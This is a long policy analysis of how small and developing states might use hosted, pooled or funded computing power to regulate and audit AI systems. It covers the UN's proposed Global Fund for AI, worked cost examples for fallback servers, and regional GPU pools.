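If chips came with remote controls, buying them could even give another government more control over the buyer. In a 2024 brief to the G20, T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks, opposed such controls unless countries agree to them. It argued that they would let governments watch and disable other countries' AI systems and push countries to build expensive separate supply chains. It made an exception for narrow, dangerous uses such as autonomous weapons, where remote checks might increase trust.

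### Location as a source of authority

Hosting a data centre might give a state more authority than owning a small one. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, start from the fact that every data centre has a physical location. Every state, however small, has authority over what is on its territory, and this is the easiest kind of authority to enforce. A state that tries to apply its law to machines abroad has difficulty enforcing it, and other states may object. States that host compute are therefore better placed to impose rules on AI than states that do not.

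To find out which states hold this computing power, the researchers listed the cloud regions of six American and Chinese providers in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories. The Nvidia accelerators they were looking for were available in 101 of these regions, spread across 30 countries and territories. The researchers call the 17 countries and territories with chips suited to training the "Compute North". These could, for example, require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training begins. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only older chips, which are better suited to running finished models. These states could control what companies deploy from local machines. Everywhere else is the "Compute Desert", which includes all the lower-income countries in the International Monetary Fund's classification.

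The map leaves out private clusters, public supercomputers and Google's own AI chips. It puts Finland in the Desert, although Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 accelerators. The United Arab Emirates is also in the Desert, although developers now plan one of the world's largest AI campuses there. A country's category can also change quickly. The 2023 census found accelerators in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, but the same researchers' later census, discussed above, found them only in Brazil. The two censuses may have counted different chips, but a host country does lose its authority over a provider's accelerators when the provider retires them.

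A host state's power over AI developers depends mostly on whether their work has to be done there. According to experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, one reason for the American lead is that developers elsewhere could usually send training jobs to the United States without much loss of performance. By the same reasoning, developers could avoid a host with strict rules on training. Some finished products, such as voice assistants, do need to run near their users to avoid annoying pauses before each reply, but a text chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer can run on another continent. A state can require companies by law to keep sensitive data at home, even if it doesn't yet host any accelerators.

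Richardson and colleagues found that an operator's home government may also claim authority over a data centre in another country. The host country can still get some information about how the data centre is used with little effort. Norway, for example, requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

### Regulating training runs in developing countries

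In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that developing countries should use their territory to help prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI. They argue that companies could come to train highly capable models in countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil. Under their proposal, developers who wanted time on a state supercomputer, such as India's AIRAWAT, would have to report large training runs and pause if a model showed signs of dangerous abilities and goals. Owners of private supercomputers would also have to report large runs and perhaps check their customers' identities. For foreign companies that train models in local data centres, the proposal adds random inspections, cooperation with American or international regulators, and heavy penalties for failing to report.

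Few developing countries host enough computing power for it to help them govern AI. Abungu and colleagues took 10 megawatts as the minimum for a data centre that could train a leading model. That can power about 7,000 accelerators if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. They would take more than 13 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. A one-gigawatt site would take about four days. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than one gigawatt of capacity in India. The proposal therefore makes sense for India and a few other large hosts, but not for a country with one modest data centre.

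Governments that could apply these rules may also be reluctant to send inspectors to companies they have just given tax breaks. Abungu and colleagues expect more large data centres in developing countries, partly because governments there are more desperate for investment and will offer land and tax breaks.

The paper accepts that American regulation will probably remain the main way to control the leading companies. Its proposal would be most useful if the United States or an international body already restricted dangerous training, because a host that enforced the same rules would close a loophole. This would contribute to global safety, but it would not help a health regulator deal with a chatbot that gives bad advice about malaria.

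### The fallback argument

The paper from the Portulans Institute, by Alicia García-Herrero and Soumitra Dutta, connects compute to governing power in a way that does not require companies to want the state's machines. It can be broken into five premises:

- A rule has little force if the state cannot enforce it against the company that provides the service.
- The company, or its government, can withdraw the service at any time, so a state with no alternative may not dare to enforce its rules.
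- A state that can run its most important services elsewhere can survive a withdrawal and negotiate.
- A small reserve is enough, because it only has to work like a spare wheel until the state finds another supplier.
- States should build the reserve together, because a pool costs each member less and only a coalition has enough market power to make global companies comply.

The claim about withdrawal has the weakest evidence. García-Herrero and Dutta rely on the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, which the EU's extensive rules could not prevent. But Anthropic was obeying an American order, so the shutdown is little evidence that companies leave markets to avoid regulation. García-Herrero and Dutta's paper is also dated 30 June, the day the restrictions ended, so they could not consider that customers would lose the model for only 19 days.

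The claim that a fallback makes a regulator's threat credible is easier to defend. Suppose a country of 50 million people uses a foreign company's chatbot to answer questions about medicines and benefits, and an audit finds that it gives dangerous dosage advice in one language. The regulator tells the company to fix the fault or face suspension. The figures that follow are invented.

If the regulator does nothing, the fault will cause $7 million of harm over the rest of the contract. If it suspends the service, the public will lose $8 million of essential help during the eight weeks it takes to bring in another supplier. Suspension is the worse option, so a company that knows these figures can ignore the threat to suspend. It does so even though the repair would cost only $1 million and suspension would cost it the $3 million in profit left in the contract.

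Now suppose the state can run an open-weight model that covers 20% of essential use. The loss from suspending the service falls to $6.4 million. Running this fallback adds $200,000, for a total of $6.6 million, so suspension is better than tolerating $7 million of harm. The company can work this out too, so it spends $1 million on the repair to protect its $3 million, and the state never has to use the fallback.

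In this example, the fallback makes a difference only if the fault would cause between $6.6 million and $8 million of harm. Below that range, the regulator would still not suspend the service, and above it, the threat to suspend would be credible even without the fallback. The range is wider if the state can choose which requests to cover. If the most urgent fifth of requests accounts for half of the loss, suspension costs $4.2 million, and the fallback makes a difference for any fault that would cause between $4.2 million and $8 million of harm.

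A regulator's threats can also be credible without a fallback. The regulator might suspend one service at a loss so that other suppliers believe its next threat, or the company might overestimate the harm and give in. The fallback could also be something other than state hardware, such as a standby contract with another supplier, an open-weight model on rented machines, or a telephone line staffed by nurses. Owned or pooled machines have an advantage mainly when the dispute could spread to the rented ones, for instance because the chatbot's maker also runs the cloud.

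The reserve need not be very large. If the public sends the service a million essential requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, a fifth of them would use 200 million tokens. The eight-accelerator server assumed earlier, at 2,000 tokens a second, can process about 173 million a day. To handle peaks of three times the average, the fallback would need four servers, or 32 accelerators. A country with dozens of such services would need many more accelerators.

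The best open models would not fit on one of these servers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). At 8 bits per weight, it would need at least 35 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small reserve would have to use a smaller model, whose answers might be worse, so covering 20% of requests could prevent less than 20% of the loss. Woodward and Rogoyski still think small and middle powers can realistically aim to control the running of models, though not to train frontier models. They recommend pooled regional capacity, open-weight models and negotiated guarantees of access.

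### Governing without owned compute

States already regulate much technology that they do not make or host. A ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot unless the supplier provides logs, gives auditors access and agrees to penalties. A medical regulator can order hospitals to stop using a product. A legislature can make a bank liable for the harm its AI system does, and the bank will press its supplier for evidence that the system is safe. These measures work because the state has authority over the buyer, the hospital and the bank, even if it has none over the supplier. A court in Buenos Aires did not need accelerators to declare the city's facial recognition system unconstitutional.

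Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on how states without a leading AI company are using such powers. They examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions as of July 2026, including the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Where duties apply, they generally fall on the organisations that deploy or buy AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Kenya and Nigeria, which had no cloud regions in the 2023 census, are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on AI providers. A lack of compute has evidently not stopped them from writing rules, though these are still drafts and far from being enforced.

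The same study makes it hard to believe that these states mainly lack computing power. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. More compute would help such a body find faults, but it would still have to ask someone else to act on them. This counts against the version of premise 3 in which a state governs better because it can run its own tests. The evidence is indirect, because the study did not measure how much compute each state holds.

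The strongest reply to the case for governing AI without hardware is that small markets have little to withhold. García-Herrero and Dutta call the market leverage of any single country outside the United States and China "negligible", though they think a coalition's could be decisive. The first claim seems too sweeping, since it puts Brazil and Barbados in the same category. Their argument also supports joint purchasing more than joint hardware, because they list seven mechanisms through which states can govern AI, including pooled compute, and write that market leverage gives the other six "their practical force".

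Small states could also benefit from rules that larger markets impose, if companies change their products everywhere in response. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this will happen with the EU's AI law. On one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures, because the paperwork is cheap to vary. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which is expensive to customise for each market. Both views could be right about different rules, in which case a small country might get a safer model because of European rules but none of the documents that would let its regulator check it.

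Schwab and colleagues set out to examine the scepticism of Anton Leicht, who argues that states without a frontier developer cannot realistically restrain the companies that build the models and should concentrate on how people deploy them. For most of the public services that a lower-income country would want to audit, the state has the most authority over deployment anyway.

### An island state and a large middle-income country

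The country of 50 million people in the example can do a lot without hardware. It can withhold $3 million of the company's profit, and it probably has courts and regulators that can act against local users of the product. A fallback would still help when suspending a service would hurt the public more than the fault does. But the country could probably afford four servers on its own, so its need for a fallback is a weak argument for a regional pool.

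Now suppose the customer is an island state of one million people, and its harms, losses and contract are all a fiftieth of the size. Tolerating the fault would cost the island $140,000, suspending the service would cost it $160,000, and the company would earn another $60,000 from the contract. The repair would still cost the company $1 million, because the cost does not depend on the customer's size.

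The island's fallback would have to handle only about 4,000 requests a day, just over 2% of a server's capacity, but the island would have to pay for a whole server. At the price the larger country pays, that would cost $50,000 for the eight weeks and raise the island's cost of suspension to $178,000, more than with no fallback. Even if the threat were credible, the company would rather lose $60,000 than spend $1 million.

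A pool could help if the islands also bought the service together. The table compares the large country with a single island and with 17 islands that share two servers and sign one contract.

| | Large country, no fallback | Large country, own fallback | One island, own server | 17 islands, shared servers and contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from tolerating the fault | $7 million | $7 million | $140,000 | $2.38 million |
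| Cost of suspending the service | $8 million | $6.6 million | $178,000 | $2.28 million |
| Company's profit at stake | $3 million | $3 million | $60,000 | $1.02 million |
| Company's cost of repair | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Likely result | Company ignores the threat | Company repairs the fault | Company ignores the threat | Company repairs the fault |

The joint contract gives the company a reason to make the repair, and the shared servers let the islands carry out their threat. The servers might also help keep the islands together, since an island that could not cope with a suspension would be tempted to make a separate deal. García-Herrero and Dutta leave open what would stop members of a coalition from defecting.

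An island acting alone could do better if the repair were cheap. Switching off the chatbot in the affected language might cost the company $20,000, which is worth spending to keep $60,000 of profit. Whatever the company decides, the island can also order its own hospitals to stop using the chatbot if it is willing to lose the service. It would find it much harder to get the company to retrain the model. If the islands pooled their servers but kept buying separately, each could still withhold only $60,000 of profit from the company.

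## Paying for access through grants, credits and a global fund

Somebody has to pay for the two servers and the joint contract that the 17 islands in that example need. According to Premise 4, states can obtain compute jointly without merely changing whom they depend on. The quickest arrangements need no shared building, because a donor supplies money or a company supplies time on its own machines. But the donor or company usually gets some say over which supplier the recipients use and for how long.

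### Grants, credits, loans and pooled funds

A grant is money that the recipient does not have to repay. Compute credits give free or discounted time on one provider's machines for a limited period. A concessional loan has a lower interest rate or a longer repayment period than a bank would offer. A pooled trust fund collects contributions from several donors and pays them out under one set of rules, mostly as grants. The table gives the usual terms, though contracts vary.

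| Arrangement | Who chooses the supplier | How long access lasts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The recipient, within the donor's purchasing rules | The length of the project | The recipient keeps any machines it bought but loses rented time |
| Compute credits | The company that gives them | Until the credits run out or expire | The recipient pays the normal price or moves |
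| Concessional loan | The borrowing government, within the lender's rules | As long as the equipment or contract lasts | The government may still owe money |
| Pooled trust fund | The fund's board, or recipients under its rules | Until the money or the mandate runs out | Recipients need new contributions or their own budget |

Credits give the recipient the least choice of supplier, but their expiry is a smaller problem for audits than for public services. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the audit in the earlier worked example, which took 220 accelerator-hours, would cost $660. A regulator whose credits had expired could probably afford to repeat it. Suppose a ministry had instead used the same credits to launch a public chatbot that ran on four servers with eight accelerators each. It would then have to pay about $840,000 a year at that price to keep the chatbot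 running. If a regulator found a serious fault in the chatbot, the government might not be able to afford to move it to another provider.

Loans leave the choice of supplier mostly with the borrower. *Financing the AI Triad*, a white paper from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Rwanda, which has relied heavily on concessional loans and technical assistance for its data centres and shared digital platforms, partly through a World Bank project. Rwanda set up its national data centre as a joint venture with Korea Telecom. Loans suit buildings and power lines better than accelerators, which lose most of their value within a few years. A government could still be repaying a 30-year loan long after it had scrapped the accelerators.

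### The design of the Global Fund for AI

The proposal for a Global Fund for AI began with the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group that advised UN Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 and 2024. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", with the aim of guaranteeing every country a minimum capacity rather than an equal one. The group found no existing fund with the scale and mandate to do this. It said the UN's own pooled funds struggled to raise private money, had limited expertise in AI, and did not always pay governments directly.

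That month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they asked Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions. The United Nations published its answer, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the following July. It sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" because private investors will put money into a country with a busy technology sector but rarely into one with unreliable electricity.

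| Tier | Typical computing | Typical rules and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Little computing power, weak connectivity, unstable energy | Usually no national AI strategy, or no plan to carry it out |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic machines in universities or government | Often a strategy; regulation emerging but fragmented |
| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized national data centres or clusters | A strategy in progress; data rules under development |
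| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Working data governance across sectors |
| 4, "AI developers" | Enough domestic capacity to train large models | AI built into national policy; adaptive governance |

The tiers describe economic development reasonably well but are a poor guide to oversight. They rest on the assumption that computing and regulation advance together, yet Kenya and Nigeria, neither of which had a cloud region in the 2023 census, are drafting demanding duties for AI providers. The top tier is for countries that can train large models, which auditors do not need to do. A country with good auditors and strong courts but little computing power would have no obvious place in the scheme.

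The fund would concentrate on countries in tier 0, and on tier 1 where appropriate. It would give them what the design calls a minimum irreducible capacity, made up of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. The United Nations expects this minimum to be similar in size across countries at first, but does not say how many accelerators it would include. A similar minimum makes sense for computing because a country cannot buy a fraction of a server. However, the smallest states would leave most of their computing capacity idle unless they shared it.

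Guterres proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move an unspecified group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The UN classes 92 of its members as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. If the fund were split equally among them, each would get $11 million to $33 million in total, to cover training, data and strategy as well as machines.

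That sum is modest for building an AI industry but large for oversight. Suppose each of the 92 states carried out ten audits a year of the same size as the worked example. If the chatbots used open-weight models, the 920 audits would take about 200,000 accelerator-hours and cost about $600,000 at the rental price above. If they all used GPT-6.2 Astra, the audits would cost between $6 million and $43 million at the prices given earlier, depending on how much reasoning the model did, and OpenAI would receive the money. Employing three auditors in each state at $50,000 a year each would add about $14 million. A fund that spent $3 billion over four years could pay for the most expensive audits and the auditors' salaries with less than a tenth of its annual budget.

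The design does not set money aside for audits, however. It lists five benefits of the minimum capacity: pilot projects, better-informed policymaking, local data sets, domestic talent and a voice in international discussions. Policymaking is the closest to oversight, but it aims to give legislators, regulators and officials the knowledge to write effective rules, which is different from checking whether a particular system obeys them. A regulator could propose such checks under a national plan, but would have to compete for funding with ministries that wanted a crop-disease app or a start-up programme.

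A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including recipients' representatives, would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments, and smaller donors and civil society could give their views through an advisory group. The fund would publish contributions and decisions. It would be temporary, with benchmarks and a plan to close once it had met its goals.

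### Raising the money

The most novel proposal for filling the fund is a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. For example, if ten companies with annual revenue of $300 billion each contributed 0.05% of all of it, they would give $1.5 billion a year and reach $3 billion in two years. At 0.01%, they would take ten years to reach the same total.

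The United Nations cites a charge on airline tickets as a precedent. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, an organisation that pays for health programmes, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, raising $3 billion would take more than two decades. Passengers must pay the charge in countries that adopt it, whereas a technology company could leave a voluntary scheme after one quarter of poor results. The precedent is evidence that a tiny levy can raise large sums, but it is little guide to whether companies would volunteer to pay one.

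Another option is to copy vaccine bonds. Donor governments legally commit to pay a set amount each year for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those commitments and passes the proceeds at once to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. The donors' later payments repay the bondholders. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years.

Bonds make donors' future payments available now but do not add to them. If donors promised $100 million a year for 15 years and investors wanted 4% interest, the bonds would raise about $1.1 billion immediately, and about $0.4 billion of the donors' payments would go on interest. That interest can be worth paying for vaccines, since a child vaccinated this year may be protected for decades. The United Nations suggests that AI bonds would suit data centres, which need a lot of capital upfront. They would suit the building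 and its power supply, but donors would still be paying for the first accelerators when those were two or three generations out of date.

In a debt conversion, a creditor cancels part of what a country owes, and the country spends an equivalent amount on AI. This is attractive if the country would otherwise have repaid in full, but a country that would have defaulted on half the debt would be worse off if it promised to spend the full amount on AI. Conversion also gives less relief than it appears to if the country owes dollars and must also spend dollars on foreign chips or cloud services. Paying local auditors' salaries would avoid that problem. The design calls for safeguards but does not work through these cases.

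At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, the top of the earlier range. He called this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). On 17 July, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that recommendations for the fund would come soon, Global Issues reports. The fund was therefore still a proposal nearly two years after the advisory body's report. No government, company or foundation appears to have announced a pledge or payment by then, and it is unclear whether any did in the autumn.

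Contributions in kind have come more easily than money. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building. But a government can nominate a university institute it already pays for, so a nomination is weak evidence that it would also contribute money.

### Small local machines and rented cloud services

Under the design, countries in tiers 0 and 1 would have a minimal amount of local computing, supplemented by cloud services. They would move towards larger domestic facilities as they advanced, a step the United Nations associates with greater autonomy. The poorest countries would therefore begin with the arrangement described as a risk in premise 2. The fund is meant to reduce their exclusion from AI, but it could increase the amount of computing they rent from foreign firms.

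The effect on oversight depends on which work stays on the local server. If the regulator had priority there, the state could audit open-weight chatbots at home and rent cloud capacity for its translation services and start-ups. It would then depend more on foreign firms for public services but less for audits. Putting start-ups on the local server and auditors on a foreign cloud would cost the same but be much worse for independence. Neither arrangement would help with auditing a closed model, because its maker would still run it.

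The plan to close the fund after a few years makes this choice more important. After that, a country could keep using a local server until it broke, but it would have to pay for cloud time every month. If it had built popular services on subsidised cloud time, it would have to find the money, cut the services or accept whatever terms the provider offered. The hope is that countries will by then attract development banks and investors. Some will, but a bank is more likely to lend for a data centre with paying customers than for a regulator's test programme.

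### Other money on offer

African leaders proposed a much larger fund, of $60 billion, at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. The United Nations mentions it, then cautions that several recent announcements do not clearly identify where the money will come from. Velasco and colleagues still described the fund as "proposed" in February 2026. The best reason for a global fund alongside regional ones is that even a fully operational African fund covering all 54 African countries could leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. Many of these are small islands, which are the least able to pay for computing power alone and would gain the most from sharing it.

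The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September 2026 to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). A single foundation can act faster than a committee of governments, but it decides alone what counts as access. In October, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting to implement their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries but were still seeking money for it, according to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026).

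| Source of money | Amount | Latest known position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Proposed, February 2026 | Velasco and colleagues |
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Target set; recommendations awaited, July 2026 | UN News, Global Issues |
| Gates Foundation | $1 billion | Pledged, September 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Current AI, a coalition of governments, foundations and companies | $400 million | Launched with this initial endowment, 2025 | Velasco and colleagues |
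| Google, for AI in Africa | $37 million | Committed, 2025 | Velasco and colleagues |
| Gates Foundation and Rwanda, for an AI centre | $7.5 million | Pledged, 2025 | Velasco and colleagues |

The largest sums in the table are the least certain. The purposes also vary, from shared goods such as data sets and open-source tools at Current AI to health, farming and education at the Rwandan centre. An auditor could use some of the shared goods, especially data sets in local languages, but none of the six initiatives in the table has auditing as its stated purpose.

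The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023, could in principle take on some of the work. Its steering committee has approved a way for projects to include partners outside the UN, which partly addresses the advisory body's complaint about older funds. But the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026) lists its priorities for 2026 as support for the Scientific Panel and the UN's AI dialogue, digital public infrastructure, coordination, local work on the Global Digital Compact, and open-source software, with no mention of computing power. Signatories to COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a declaration on AI and climate, recognise that developing countries need finance and computing capacity, but the pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations.

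Company spending is harder to classify. Microsoft has announced investments of $300 million in South Africa and $1.7 billion in Indonesia, but it presumably expects customers there to pay for them. These investments may bring more accelerators into a country than any aid programme. A regulator can rent the accelerators like any other customer, but the investments give it no right to use them.

### The objection that company money deepens dependence

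Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the fund could reinforce the dependence it is meant to overcome. The UN's Scientific Panel warns that a few companies control AI. Yet the UN also wants AI to spread quickly and looks to companies to help provide the infrastructure this requires. If the same companies supply the fund with money, computing time, models and training, more countries will use AI on those companies' terms. McNeil considers spreading AI and reducing the concentration of power over it to be separate goals, and argues that the UN treats progress on the first as progress on the second.

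The design contains evidence for this view. It proposes a matching scheme in which companies would provide cheap or unprofitable services, such as compute credits, in return for a way into new markets and a supply of skilled workers. A company in such a scheme gives up some profit to acquire customers, which is not necessarily bad for the country but is a strange basis for its independence.

The UN can reply that the design limits commercial influence. Independent panels would assess investments, contributions and decisions would be public, and companies would provide services only when a country asked for them. The document calls for civil society and smaller donors to have a say "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". However, this phrase applies to the advice the fund would receive, and the document does not specify how much influence would be undue. The steering committee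 would include donors, and nothing in the design bars a company that gave $200 million from having a seat.

The form of the contribution matters more than who makes it. If Microsoft gave $50 million in cash and an independent office used it to buy computing time by competitive tender, Google or a local firm could win the contract. If Microsoft gave the same amount in credits, the recipients would have to use its cloud, however fair the committee was. McNeil's objection is therefore strong against credits but much weaker against cash, provided that the donor has no say in the purchase. The objection is also somewhat too broad. Nvidia chips in a domestically owned data centre are a continuing dependence, as McNeil says, but unlike a state that relies on credits, a state with installed chips and an open-weight model can keep testing when its supplier objects.

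Velasco and colleagues propose numerical limits that the UN design lacks. No donor would have more than 20% of the votes, and compute would be subject to a 25% "vendor cap". They don't explain how the cap would work, but it presumably limits each supplier's share of spending. If it applied to the fund as a whole, a recipient country could still get all its computing from one company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also receive 25% each, which would put three-quarters of the fund's computing under US jurisdiction. A US order in June shut off Fable 5 at all three companies, so a fund would do better to also cap the combined share of suppliers from any one country.

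Commercial influence can begin before a fund exists. In September 2026 the UN launched a tool that helps governments write national AI strategies. Lesotho was its first user, and its first question was access to compute. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' programme for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* lists the marketing chief of G42, the Emirati AI company, on the launch panel and a Microsoft data centre director as its moderator. Ministers from Lesotho, Senegal and Guinea and a managing director of the German development agency GIZ were also on the programme, and a panel discussion does not commit a government to a supplier. But if a country accepts a supplier's view of its needs while writing its strategy, it may have little left to decide when it receives a grant.

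### What older development funds suggest

Velasco and colleagues compared nine development funds to find features worth copying. They favour shared decision-making, local ownership, predictable finance, clear measures of results, and safeguards against misuse. They also identify capture by profit-seeking companies and reliance on too few donors as recurrent failures. Their evidence comes mainly from health, climate and infrastructure, and they stress that nobody has tested whether it applies to AI. All nine funds are still operating, so the comparison cannot show directly why some funds last and others don't.

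Their ratings do allow a narrower question about which funds have had predictable money. Six of the nine are most relevant here.

| Fund | Main sources of money | Predictability | Balance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi | Governments, foundations, companies, vaccine bonds | Multi-year commitments | Donors have disproportionate influence |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | Many donors, with co-financing | Predictable payments | Donors dominate |
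| Global Infrastructure Facility | Several donors and private partners | Multi-year cycles | Emerging economies have seats |
| Green Climate Fund | Donor pledges | Delayed by late pledges | Unequal |
| Adaptation Fund | A 2% share of carbon credits, later mainly donations | Disrupted when the carbon market declined | Balanced |
| UN Technology Bank | Voluntary contributions | Inconsistent payments | Balanced |

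The ratings fit poorly with the idea that shared control makes a fund effective. Gavi and the health Global Fund have had the most money and fairly predictable payments, but donors have a great deal of power in both. The Adaptation Fund and the UN Technology Bank share control more evenly and have had funding problems. This may be because donors give more, and for longer, when they can direct the spending. The Global Infrastructure Facility is an exception, but it prepares projects for private investors, who rarely put money into tier 0 countries. Six cases cannot establish a trade-off, but they give reason to doubt that a 20% limit on votes would leave funding unaffected.

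The UN Technology Bank's income suggests that the Global Fund for AI could struggle to raise money. Like the Global Fund, the bank is a UN body that supports technology in the poorest countries through voluntary contributions. It receives about $40 million a year, and at that rate it would take 75 years to collect $3 billion. The Adaptation Fund's experience suggests that the proposed transaction contribution could also be unreliable. That fund received a share of carbon credits automatically, without appealing to donors each year, but its income fell when the carbon market did. Technology sales are a broader and probably steadier base, but the contribution would also be optional, which is a further weakness.

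The United Nations models the AI fund's payments on the Global Fund, which has supported health programmes in over 100 countries since 2002. National committees draw up plans, independent reviewers assess them, and payments depend on results. In October 2026 the Global Fund had a funding gap of $5.36 billion (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*). That gap is bigger than the AI fund's entire target, and both funds would seek money from many of the same governments. A health minister could reasonably ask why a donor that cannot pay for malaria drugs should pay for accelerators. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that technology usually gets cheaper, so a country that waits may get more for its money. Falling prices are a better reason to delay buying chips than to delay auditing systems that already decide who gets benefits.

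Their two examples of failure are less convincing. They say that drug companies' seats on Gavi's board helped keep prices secret, and that in the first year of the COVID-19 vaccines more than 80% of Pfizer-BioNTech doses went to rich countries through direct deals, bypassing COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines. But no rule about board seats would prevent such deals, and an AI fund that tried to buy accelerators during a shortage could be bypassed in the same way. As evidence of a narrow donor base, they note that 50 donors gave 92% of the money in one of the health Global Fund's funding rounds. Fifty is not obviously few, and the share given by the largest one or two would be more informative. The example of Liberia, where indicators chosen by donors displaced local health targets, is more worrying.

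A similar problem could arise with audits. Velasco and colleagues suggest measuring utilisation and the typical number of hours used for inference. A start-up that ran a chatbot all day would score higher on both than a regulator that used a server for three weeks, found a dangerous fault and spent the next two months arguing with the supplier. If payments depended on these measures, the centre's managers would have a reason to give the regulator's computing time to the start-up. To support oversight, a fund would have to count published audits and the corrections that followed, though a regulator under pressure to produce audits could publish many trivial ones.

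The funds also differ from the UN's AI design in how long they are meant to last. Velasco and colleagues recommend new funding rounds every three to five years and a reserve equal to 12 months of spending, which would be $750 million for a fund paying out $3 billion over four years. The UN design is instead meant to provide quick payments and an early exit. That may work for a one-off purchase such as a server or a set of test questions in Hausa. But audits have to be repeated whenever a supplier changes its model, and trained auditors will leave for the companies they used to examine if nobody pays their salaries in the fifth year.

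## Regional pools and jointly owned facilities

Premise 4, that states can obtain compute jointly without merely changing whom they depend on, is more plausible for shared machines than for credits. Credits end when the donor's money runs out, while states that own a machine together can keep it working for as long as they pay for its power and repairs. The premise also depends on operational control, since a state could own a sixth of a data centre in a neighbouring country without being able to start or stop anything in it.

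### Four forms of sharing

In joint purchasing, several states negotiate one contract with a seller, and each receives its own machines or rented hours. In a regional GPU pool, the states put their GPUs in one host country and use them under common rules. With linked national centres, each country keeps its machines at home and reserves part of their time for the others. A single international facility belongs to an organisation that states create by treaty, which has its own staff and is legally separate from the host country.

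| Form | Owner | Operator | Who allocates time | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint purchasing of rented time | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Each state, for the hours it bought | The provider, sometimes on a government's order |
| Joint purchasing of hardware | Each state | Each state | Each state | Each state |
| Regional pool | The members jointly, or the host | Usually an institution in the host country | A joint committee | The operator and the host's government |
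| Linked national centres | Each state | Each state | A joint body for the shared part, each state for the rest | Each state, but only its own centre |
| Single international facility | The treaty organisation | The organisation's staff | The organisation's council | The staff, or the host if it cuts the power or breaks the treaty |

These are the usual arrangements, and a contract can change any of them. But in every form, an administrator with system access can stop a computing job before a committee can meet.

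States gain from sharing mainly because they need large machines at different times. Suppose each of ten countries needs one on 20 random days a year. If each bought its own, each machine would stand idle about 95% of the time. If they shared a single machine, then on any day when one country wanted it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the other nine wanted it too. With two machines, a country might have to wait only if at least two others wanted one on the same day, and the chance of that is about 8%. An auditor can usually wait a few days, so two machines could do nearly all the work of ten. Sharing works less well if demand comes in bursts, for example because a company releases a new chatbot and every regulator in the region wants to test it that week.

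### What the Bridgetown summit proposed

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

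Most proposals for shared computing aim to help countries build AI. This one is closer to the case for oversight because it came from a meeting about safety, alongside a call for stronger institutions to manage AI risks. Before the meeting, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that many countries lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere, as well as the computing power and talent to develop their own.

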